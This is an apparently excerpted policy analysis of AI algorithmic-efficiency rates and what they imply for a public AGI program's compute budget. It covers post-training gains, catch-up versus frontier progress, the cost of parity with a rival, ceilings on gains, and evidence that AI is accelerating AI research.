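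The base year also matters because a program that starts now would use reasoning models from the beginning. If its estimate of today's compute requirement already assumes these models, applying the tenfold gain from the first reasoning models would count that gain twice. The gain applies only when the estimate comes from older models, for example from extending the trend of the GPT series up to GPT-4o.

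Some evidence suggests that post-training gains recur. Training verifiers on each step gave a further gain of about 8x over the earlier kind of verifier. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its progress came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning methods are improving too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites experiments in which a newer method raised scores more than twice as much as a common older one for each tenfold increase in compute. At twice the gain per tenfold increase, an improvement that used to take 100 times more reinforcement learning compute takes only 10 times more. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the advantage may differ in large runs.

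Other gains look exhausted. Davidson and colleagues thought picking the most common of many answers was a one-time gain, since there may not be a much better way to choose. Part of OpenAI's 18 months of progress came from spending more compute on reinforcement learning rather than from using compute more efficiently.

That extra compute added little to the total at first. Before September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could then increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. From a 100-to-1 ratio, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. The second raises it by 82%, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would again need more training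 compute than GPT-5.

### Why there is no reliable annual rate

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will apply stricter safeguards to its models, gives the only published annual rate for post-training alone, 3x. Anthropic calls the figure an informal estimate and offers no reasoning for it, and Epoch AI doubts that the company meant readers to take it seriously. Multiplying this by a pretraining rate of 3x gives 9x a year, close to Anson Ho's guess of 10x for all training. But both figures rest mainly on judgment, so the match adds little confidence in either.

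Few developers publish the post-training compute figures needed to fit a trend. DeepSeek is a partial exception. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training of V3, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2%. This figure is incomplete because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distilling another of its models, R1, and the total excludes the chip-hours used for R1.

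A year later, DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits a better reinforcement learning method and more post-training compute for performance comparable to GPT-5's. Only the better method counts as algorithmic progress, but outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed because both changed together.

The 2026 evidence shows that post-training now uses a lot of compute, but not how quickly it is becoming more efficient. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its programming model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. Cursor had scaled up the reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) asks researchers to report the total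 FLOP of reinforcement learning and how much of it goes to generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. If developers reported these figures, researchers could estimate a trend in efficiency.

Better data may explain much of the recent progress in post-training, as it seems to in pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a post-training process with no new algorithms. DeepSeek instead built automated systems that create tasks and practice environments, then used more of both in reinforcement learning. A public program could copy the published method at little cost, but it would have to build or buy the tasks.

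On present evidence, further post-training gains are likely, but a steady 3x per year for five years is a guess. If those gains stopped after two years, the total reduction in the example would be 2,187-fold, slightly less than with the single tenfold gain.

### When the two rates may be multiplied

Multiplying a pretraining rate by a post-training rate is correct only if the pretraining rate excludes post-training and both rates refer to the same kind of task. The post-training gain must also stay the same when the base model changes, and post-training itself must take little compute.

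The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues meets the first condition, because it measures only how well models predict text. Estimates based on benchmark scores or time horizons often don't, because they include released models that developers have already post-trained. Suppose pretraining improves by 3x a year and post-training by 2x. A study that fully captured both would measure 6x. A planner who mistook 6x for the pretraining rate and multiplied by 2x again would assume 12x, and after five years the budget would be too small by a factor of 32. The published studies capture post-training only in part, so the real overlap is between zero and the full post-training gain.

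It is also difficult to match the tasks on which the two gains are measured. Multiplying a pretraining rate measured on general text by a post-training gain measured on mathematics gives a combined rate that may be right for mathematics and too high for everything else.

The two stages also affect each other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because it was practical to vary both stages there. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly fixed amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models with more pretraining. A small language model they trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

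Because of this interaction, multiplying the two rates will understate the gain if a program uses better pretraining methods to build a stronger base model, since reinforcement learning will then add more than before. If the program instead cuts pretraining and expects reinforcement learning to make up the difference, multiplying the rates will overstate the saving, because a weaker base model gains less from reinforcement learning.

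Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and extra pretraining often raised that chance more. A single compute figure does not show this difference between the stages. A program that needs models to find answers they have never come close to finding may therefore gain less from post-training than first-attempt scores suggest.

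The last condition follows from how the compute adds up. A compute-equivalent gain reduces the pretraining a program needs, but the program still has to carry out the post-training:

training compute = (pretraining compute today ÷ (pretraining gain × post-training gain)) + post-training compute

With Epoch AI's round figures for GPT-4.5, a pretraining gain of 243 and a post-training gain of 10 together reduce the $200m pretraining cost by a factor of 2,430, to about $82,000. If post-training still costs $2m, the total falls from $202m to $2.08m, a factor of only 97. This illustration is pessimistic, because reinforcement learning costs less on a smaller model and its methods also improve. Still, the product of the two gains is an upper limit on the total saving, and the real saving depends on how quickly post-training gets cheaper.

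Researchers do not yet agree on how much compute post-training should get. For one small model in the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls, with pretraining always taking the most. Neither result comes from models close to the size an AGI program would train.

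### From training costs to running costs

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that the owner of a reasoning model pays for its long intermediate steps every time someone uses it. By contrast, a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user.

Ord also compared two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from longer thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the charts have no numbers on their compute axes and show only a few points, and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since. But Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking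 is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks the model can already sometimes do.

Epoch AI mainly objects that the extra running cost does not last, because the cost of any fixed capability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3x in eight months, which is a rate of 5.2x a year.

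### Why a falling price is not a training rate

Prices fall faster in the newest figures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize Epoch AI's September 2026 report *The plunging price of thought*, which found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in science, mathematics and games fell 13x a year. In early 2025, a version of o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. An earlier Epoch AI study found falls of 9x to 900x a year, but it measured the price per token, and newer models often use many more tokens for each answer.

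Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75x a year, and the rate slows to 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. One reader added that AI companies have been losing money, so their investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. Neither effect is related to the compute needed to train a model.

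*The Price of Progress* tries to remove such effects from its own figure of 5x to 10x a year, which covers April 2024 to November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which leave little room for high profit margins because anyone can run them, and divided out the improvement in hardware. They attribute the remaining gain, about 3x a year, to better algorithms.

That 3x, which comes from prices, measures how much less computation it takes to *run* a model of a given quality. Developers can achieve this while using more computation for training, for example by training a large model and then distilling it into a small one. The 3x is similar to the pretraining rate, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it next to Epoch AI's training estimate and Dario Amodei's guess, with halving times of 6 to 8 months for all three. But the price-based rate and the pretraining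 rate measure different quantities, so they do not confirm each other, and a planner should not multiply them.

Using 13x a year as a training rate would be a much worse mistake. Over five years it compounds to about 371,000x, compared with 243x at *a* = 3, so the budget for the final run would be too small by a factor of about 1,500.

GPT-5 shows why a budget needs separate lines for final training runs, experiments and running the model. No single rate describes how all three changed. Spending on final runs probably fell, while spending on experiments rose. The smaller model costs less to run per token but writes more tokens when it reasons, so the cost of running it could rise or fall depending on how hard users' questions were.

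The budget for running models also depends on the program's goal. If the program needs a fixed capability, its cost per task should fall quickly. If it always wants the best model available, its cost per task rises. *The Price of Progress* found that running the leading models gets 3x to 18x more expensive each year, and that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per answer. If a program pays $1m for a million tasks in its first year, the same tasks in the fifth year would cost $1,600 if the price fell 5x a year, or $81m if the program kept moving to the newest model and the price rose 3x a year.

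Even the hardware rate differs between training and use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity measured by chip speed grew 2.6x. Chips' performance at running agents is evidently improving faster than their peak speed, so a value of *h* based on peak speed may be too low for the running line.

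Reinforcement learning falls between the two kinds of cost. The model's many attempts are inference, so methods that make inference cheaper also make reinforcement learning cheaper. But it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining. A program that moved from pretraining alone to an even split of FLOP between the two would pay 50% more for the same total.

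## Whether a public program gets the same gains as the leading companies

The rates so far come almost entirely from models that private companies built. A public program will start later than those companies and see only part of what they know. The rate it can expect depends on whether another developer has already reached the capability it wants and how much it can learn from that developer.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

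Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain from better algorithms in reaching capabilities that no model has yet. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly in released models, but to measure frontier progress, they have to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match the newest model.

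Catching up to a capability is probably faster than reaching it first. Once a strong model exists, later developers can use it to write training data for smaller ones. They also know that the capability is possible, and they may have learned how the first developer reached it.

No existing model can do everything an AGI program aims for, so a program with a fixed target depends on frontier progress until some developer reaches that target, and on catch-up progress afterwards. Suppose the target needs 1,000 times more compute than the program can buy, and frontier progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year. The program would reach the target after 6.3 years. If a rival reaches it after four years, and catch-up progress then cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 each year, the program would take 5.1 years in total.

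A program that promises a better model every year needs frontier progress to lead, but it can use the catch-up rate if the goal is only to follow. As an illustration, if the leader's largest training runs grow 5x a year, matching its year-old model takes a fifteenth of the leader's current compute with catch-up at 3x a year, and a fiftieth at 10x. To match the leader's current model, the program needs frontier progress as fast as the leader's.

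### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the catch-up rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He tracked the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. The models he studied came out between March 2023 and September 2025. He fitted a separate line for each of twelve index scores, from 5 to 60.

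| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023–July 2025 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024–July 2025 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024–September 2025 | 17x |
| 40 | 6 | January–September 2025 | 17x |
| 45 | 6 | February–September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August–September 2025 | 2.1x |

*Selected from Scher's twelve levels.*

The median of the twelve rates is 16x a year. Scher also averaged their logarithms, using weights he chose, and got 57x, which he rounds to 60x. The median is the better summary because the weighted mean would fall to about 25x without the level at 45. His forecast for the following year, which also took other studies into account, was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

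As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with an eleventh of the training compute, which implies algorithmic progress of about 46x a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and writes about seven times as much text. At Scher's preferred prices, running it through the index cost about $38, 11 times the $3.40 for the older one. A program that trains a model once and runs it for years might spend more on running the newer model than it saved on training.

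### The dispute over outliers

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. He said many people believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, in which case almost any competent successor would look like a large advance. He suggested measuring catch-up to models like these separately from catch-up to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

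Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought this was still a large change from dropping two models.

His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the slopes vary enormously and depend on choices that should not matter much. At an index score of 10, for example, the rate is 70x a year with the compute estimates Scher used for his main result, but 1.15x with only those that Epoch AI rates as confident. When he included the least certain estimates, the rate at one index score was above 10¹⁶. Scher replied that the method can't establish a particular number, but that most of its results are still well above the 3x he used to believe.

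Shah also thought newer models were more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training. Many of them are also reasoning models, whose gains come partly from longer answers. Scher counts reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, which is right for a training budget but not for the budget for running the models. Shah still agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up.

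### A forecast that came due

Scher and Shah each made a testable forecast of how far the compute needed for a given score would fall in a year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP.

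Nobody can settle these forecasts as worded, because the index changed. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company retired that version in December 2025 and rebuilt the index several times before the deadline. VentureBeat reported that the first rebuild alone lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp dropped to 32.9, the score listed in Design for Online's *DeepSeek*. In August 2026, the best model scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so no model had yet reached 65 on the new scale.

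Epoch AI's capability scale provides partial evidence. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists a score of 144 for that model, and Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the same score for an Alibaba model released five months later. The Alibaba model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Its training compute has to be guessed. Scher estimated that the similar Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and The Decoder reported that Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3.5 generation on considerably more data. If Alibaba used up to twice as much data, the newer model took between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

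On that guess, the requirement fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.9 in five months, and it probably fell further before the deadline. In April 2026 Alibaba released another model of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 43.5 on the rebuilt index, according to Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026). DeepSeek scored 32.9, so a smaller model could perhaps have matched it by September. The year's catch-up was therefore probably at least 2.4x, and both 13x and 20x remain possible.

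A government that writes an index score into a program's target will run into the same problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B now scores 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)*, and its score changed only because the tests did. A target that has to last five or ten years needs a fixed set of tests that the government keeps and runs itself.

### Compute at the frontier, methods below it

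A high catch-up rate is a poor guide to what a program would have to spend to match the best models. Mertens and colleagues, whose study of 809 models gave the shared rate of about 3.5x a year, also compared the best models from their first and last periods. The first, Llama 2 70B, scored 30% on MMLU-Pro, and the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two, while the methods that all developers shared improved 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for 81% of the combined gain.

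The paper's full breakdown also includes the developer's own methods and factors specific to each model. It attributes 77% of the earlier model's performance to compute and 88% of the later model's. The score rose by less than the extra compute alone would have raised it, because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the 5,000-fold figure is based on an outsider's estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute still supplies 76% of the combined gain in the simple calculation. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without any of these estimates, and compute remained the main factor. Their exclusion of reasoning models is a more serious limit, because those models improved a great deal with little extra training compute. With the ten excluded models added, progress at the frontier depended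 less on compute, though compute still mattered most.

Anthropic's example also suggests that good methods can make up for some of a shortfall in compute, even at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet its Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. By then, however, Anthropic was spending far more than it had the year before.

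Methods matter much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally. A program that knew only the shared methods would have cut its compute by about 7.5x. The rest of the reduction came from what the paper calls "secret sauce", which includes good data and strong models to learn from as well as better algorithms.

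### Secrecy, open models and distillation

A state-run program will not automatically learn the leading companies' private methods. Mertens and colleagues conclude that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume. The program could hire people who know the methods, license them, or rediscover them through its own experiments, but all of these take money and time. If it relies only on what every developer knows, the shared rate of 3.5x is a better guide than Scher's 16x. Even 3.5x may be too high for a new organization that needs a few years to learn to apply published methods well.

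Open models also help. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the finished parameters of many of their models, so a program can download one instead of pretraining its own. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, as Willison noted. The difference in training compute is smaller than those sizes suggest, because training compute depends on the number of parameters used for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026).

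Both models were still about ten points behind the leader. A program that downloads a model also doesn't get the training data or the developer's experience. If the developer stops publishing, or the government decides it cannot trust foreign parameters for sensitive work, the program will have to do its own pretraining. A budget that relies on open models should include a contingency for this.

Distillation makes catch-up even faster, but only while the program has a stronger model to learn from. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main 2025 estimate because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. Scher includes them because he expects developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. He also notes that developers can lose access to those models, citing reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's employees from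 Claude. A government can reasonably use a rate that includes distillation if it has permission to distill the best current models. Without that permission, it should use a lower rate or distill only from open models.

A program at the frontier has no stronger model to distill from, so it has to train its own teachers. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* describes how DeepSeek did something similar for V3.2-Exp, fine-tuning five specialist models and distilling them into one. The budget then has to include the cost of training the teachers as well.

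### What parity costs

A program that aims for parity has to match its rival's effective compute. If the two start with equally good methods, parity after *t* years requires

program's compute × (program's rate)ᵗ = rival's compute × (rival's rate)ᵗ

and therefore

program's compute ÷ rival's compute = (rival's rate ÷ program's rate)ᵗ

If the program's algorithms improve at the same rate as its rival's, the gains cancel, and the program's budget follows the rival's spending. If the rival's algorithms improve 3x a year and the program's improve 2.5x, the rival's gains exceed the program's by a factor of 1.2 a year, or about 2.5 over five years.

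| Program's annual rate | Compute needed after five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 times the rival's | 1.0 times |
| 2.5x | 2.5 times | 6.2 times |
| 2x | 7.6 times | 58 times |
| 1.5x | 32 times | 1,024 times |

*Illustration: the rival improves 3x a year and both start with equal methods.*

The difference between 3x and 2.5x a year is far too small for any existing study to detect, yet after five years it puts the program's methods about ten months behind the rival's and multiplies the compute needed for parity by about 2.5. A program that always learned of new methods ten months late would need the same extra compute, but that factor would stay constant, while a slower rate makes it keep growing. A parity program therefore has good reason to spend money on researchers and experiments that keep its rate close to the rival's.

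### How fast the rival's spending grows

If a public program and its rival make algorithmic progress at the same rate, the largest uncertainty in the budget for matching it is how much the rival will spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending had risen from $433m in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40bn and was growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

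Growth of 4x a year cannot last through a five-year program. Anthropic's spending would reach $640bn after two years and about $41 trillion after five, more than the annual output of the American economy. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter increases about 2.5x a year. A company whose compute grows faster than that has to take a rising share of the total from other buyers, which it cannot do indefinitely.

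The slowdown may not come soon, though. The largest developers are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops them.

The table shows what parity would cost if a rival spends $40bn this year and its spending grows more slowly than at present.

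| Yearly growth in the rival's spending | Parity after five years, equal rates | Parity after five years, program at 2.5x and rival at 3x |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40bn | $100bn |
| 1.5x | $304bn | $756bn |
| 2x | $1.3 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

*Illustration: annual compute spending, with both sides paying the same price for computing.*

A program with few users does not have to match the compute the rival uses to serve customers. That was less than a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so leaving it out would not change the order of magnitude of any figure in the table.

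### Why better algorithms may raise spending

The rival's spending probably depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, though the cancellation assumes that it doesn't. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that more efficient chips and software have made computing cheaper, but use has grown so fast that total spending keeps rising. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

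Whether spending rises depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which a company buys more AI capability when its price falls by 1%. The price of a given amount of effective compute falls by *a* × *h* a year, so

yearly growth in spending = (*a* × *h*)^(*e* − 1)

At *e* = 1, spending stays constant, because purchases grow just as fast as the price falls. Below 1, efficiency saves money. Above 1, it raises spending, and faster progress raises it more. If *e* is 1.5 and *h* is 1.3, spending grows 1.6x a year at *a* = 2 and 3.6x a year at *a* = 10. After five years it has risen 11-fold in the first case and about 610-fold in the second. (The value of *e* is invented, and no company could keep up the second rate for long.)

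Nobody has measured *e* for frontier developers. Their spending has grown rapidly while algorithms improved, which is consistent with a value above 1. But competition, rising revenue and investors' hopes could have produced much of that growth even if algorithms had not improved. The evidence from Axios mostly concerns the use of finished models, and companies may respond differently when training gets cheaper.

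A high assumed rate is therefore no reason to cut a parity program's budget, and it may be a reason to increase it. A planner who raises *a* from 3 to 10 should also consider whether the rival would buy more computing because it had become much more productive. If so, the program has to buy more as well.

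## What happens when the rate changes during the program

All the calculations so far hold *a* constant, but it is unlikely to stay constant over five years and very unlikely to over ten. AI now does part of the research that produces better algorithms, which could raise the rate. The rate would fall if research became harder or ran short of chips.

### Multiplying the yearly rates

To allow for a changing rate, a planner gives each year its own value of *a* and multiplies:

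total gain after *t* years = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₜ

The table compares a constant rate of 3x with two paths that change after year two. In one, the logarithmic pace doubles, which cuts the halving time from 7.6 months to 3.8 and squares the annual rate to 9x. In the other, the annual rate drops to 1.5x.

| Path | Yearly rates | Total gain | Equivalent constant rate | Hardware cost after five years |
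|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 243x | 3.0x | $1.1bn |
| Faster after year two | 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 | 6,561x | 5.8x | $41m |
| Slower after year two | 3, 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 30x | 2.0x | $8.9bn |

*Illustration: $1 trillion of hardware today, h = 1.3.*

These programs are indistinguishable for the first two years. By year five their costs differ by a factor of 216, and if the new rates lasted until year ten, the factor would be about 1.7 million.

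An ordinary average of the yearly rates gives the wrong total. The rates in the faster path average 6.6x, but five years at 6.6x would multiply to a gain of about 12,500x, almost twice the true figure. The equivalent constant rate is the geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the total gain.

The order of fast and slow years affects the total cost of a program that buys more computing every year, though not the price of a single run in year five. The earlier program spends $10bn in its first year and needs effective compute to grow tenfold annually. If *a* is 3x for two years and then 1.5x for two, the five-year total is $2.2 trillion. If the slow years come first, it is $2.7 trillion, because the program has to buy extra chips sooner. At a constant 3x, the total would be $700bn.

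As before, the dates vary less than the costs. If a run today costs 1,000 times the money available, the program can afford it after 3.7 years on the faster path, 5.1 years at a constant 3x, and 8.3 years on the slower path. A ten-year program would reach the target in all three cases, but a five-year program would reach it only on the faster path.

### A ceiling on the total gain

Training a model to a given capability must require some minimum amount of computation, since the model has to process enough information to learn the work. Nobody knows how far today's methods are from that limit, but the effect of an assumed limit on a ten-year budget is easy to calculate. In the table, all algorithmic progress stops once the total gain reaches a ceiling, while hardware keeps getting cheaper.

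| Annual rate until the ceiling | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000x | Ceiling of 1,000x | Ceiling of 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $1.3bn | $1.3bn | $1.3bn | $1.3bn |
| 2x | $71m | $71m | $73m | $725m |
| 3x | $1.2m | $7.3m | $73m | $725m |
| 10x | $7 | $7.3m | $73m | $725m |

*Illustration: hardware cost after ten years, $1 trillion today, h = 1.3. The ceilings are invented.*

With a ceiling of 1,000x, the highest cost is about 17 times the lowest, compared with about 170 million times without a ceiling. The rate then mostly determines when the program reaches the ceiling, which takes three years at 10x, a little over six at 3x, and ten at 2x. For year ten, the planner most needs to know the height of the ceiling, which can't be inferred from the published annual rates.

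A 10,000-fold ceiling is much lower than the gain from ten years at 10x, but it is still large. In this example, it would cut the requirement from about 7,000 times GPT-4's training compute to less than GPT-4's.

Progress would probably slow down before it stopped. Suppose *a* starts at 3x, the ceiling is 10,000x, and each year's logarithmic gain is proportional to the logarithmic gain still available. The yearly rate then falls from 2.8x in the first year to 1.4x in the tenth, and the total gain is 63x after five years and about 610x after ten. A constant rate of 3x would give 243x after five years. The ceiling therefore cuts the five-year gain to about a quarter, even though that gain is still far below the ceiling.

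### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI does a growing share of their research. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug training systems and run experiments, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* in The Decoder. Anthropic says its Claude models can do the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

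The best outside evidence that this has sped up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

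METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability scale. Scores on that scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9.

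When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because the scale understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Either way, 1.4 is the more cautious figure for a program that cannot use Anthropic's methods.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

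Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

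Mowshowitz also notes that the case for acceleration is much weaker if only public models are counted. Their progress could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace before or after it. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic has used only internally. Some well-informed people expected less acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

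Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI doubles the rate of progress compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Days later, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall pace and the progress it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

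### Why a faster index is not the same as a faster rate

A capability index rises when a developer uses more training compute as well as when its algorithms improve. If *c* is the yearly growth in training compute and *k* is the number of points the index gains per unit of ln(effective compute), then

yearly rise in the index = *k* × (ln *a* + ln *c*)

Suppose the index starts to rise *s* times as fast while *k* and *c* stay the same. Algorithms then have to supply the entire increase, and the new annual rate is

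new *a* = *a*ˢ × *c*^(*s* − 1)

| Speed-up of the index (*s*) | New *a* if training compute is flat | New *a* if training compute grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.2x | 5.8x |
| 1.4 | 4.7x | 7.2x |
| 2 | 9x | 27x |
| 3 | 27x | 243x |

*Illustration: a = 3 before the speed-up.*

METR considers an index of 1.3 to 3 plausible, which corresponds to algorithmic progress of 4.2x to 243x a year. Cotra similarly estimates that doubling overall progress would require algorithmic gains to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Starting from 3x a year, that would mean 16x to 27x a year.

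A planner should not budget for 27x a year, because the index covers only one year of the faster pace. Over five years, that rate would compound to a gain of about 14 million x. If the rate were 27x for one year and 3x for the other four, the total gain would be 2,187x.

The conversion also assumes that *k* has not changed, which nobody outside Anthropic can verify. Companies now do much more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and METR's evidence mostly concerns such tasks. If this training raises index scores more than other abilities, the index could climb twice as fast while the compute needed for general capability changes much less. *c* is the growth in compute behind the particular models on the index, so it can jump when a company introduces a larger model, even if its long-run average is steady.

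Any quantity that grows by a fixed percentage appears to speed up when plotted on a linear scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* therefore uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so that steady growth appears as a roughly straight line that bends only if the growth rate changes.

### What the acceleration requires

Faster algorithmic progress needs a much larger increase in research work. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing for experiments matter equally:

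speed of research = √labor × √experiment compute

Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast, with no more experiment compute than there would otherwise have been, requires 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so that multiple has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the present increase at perhaps tenfold, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

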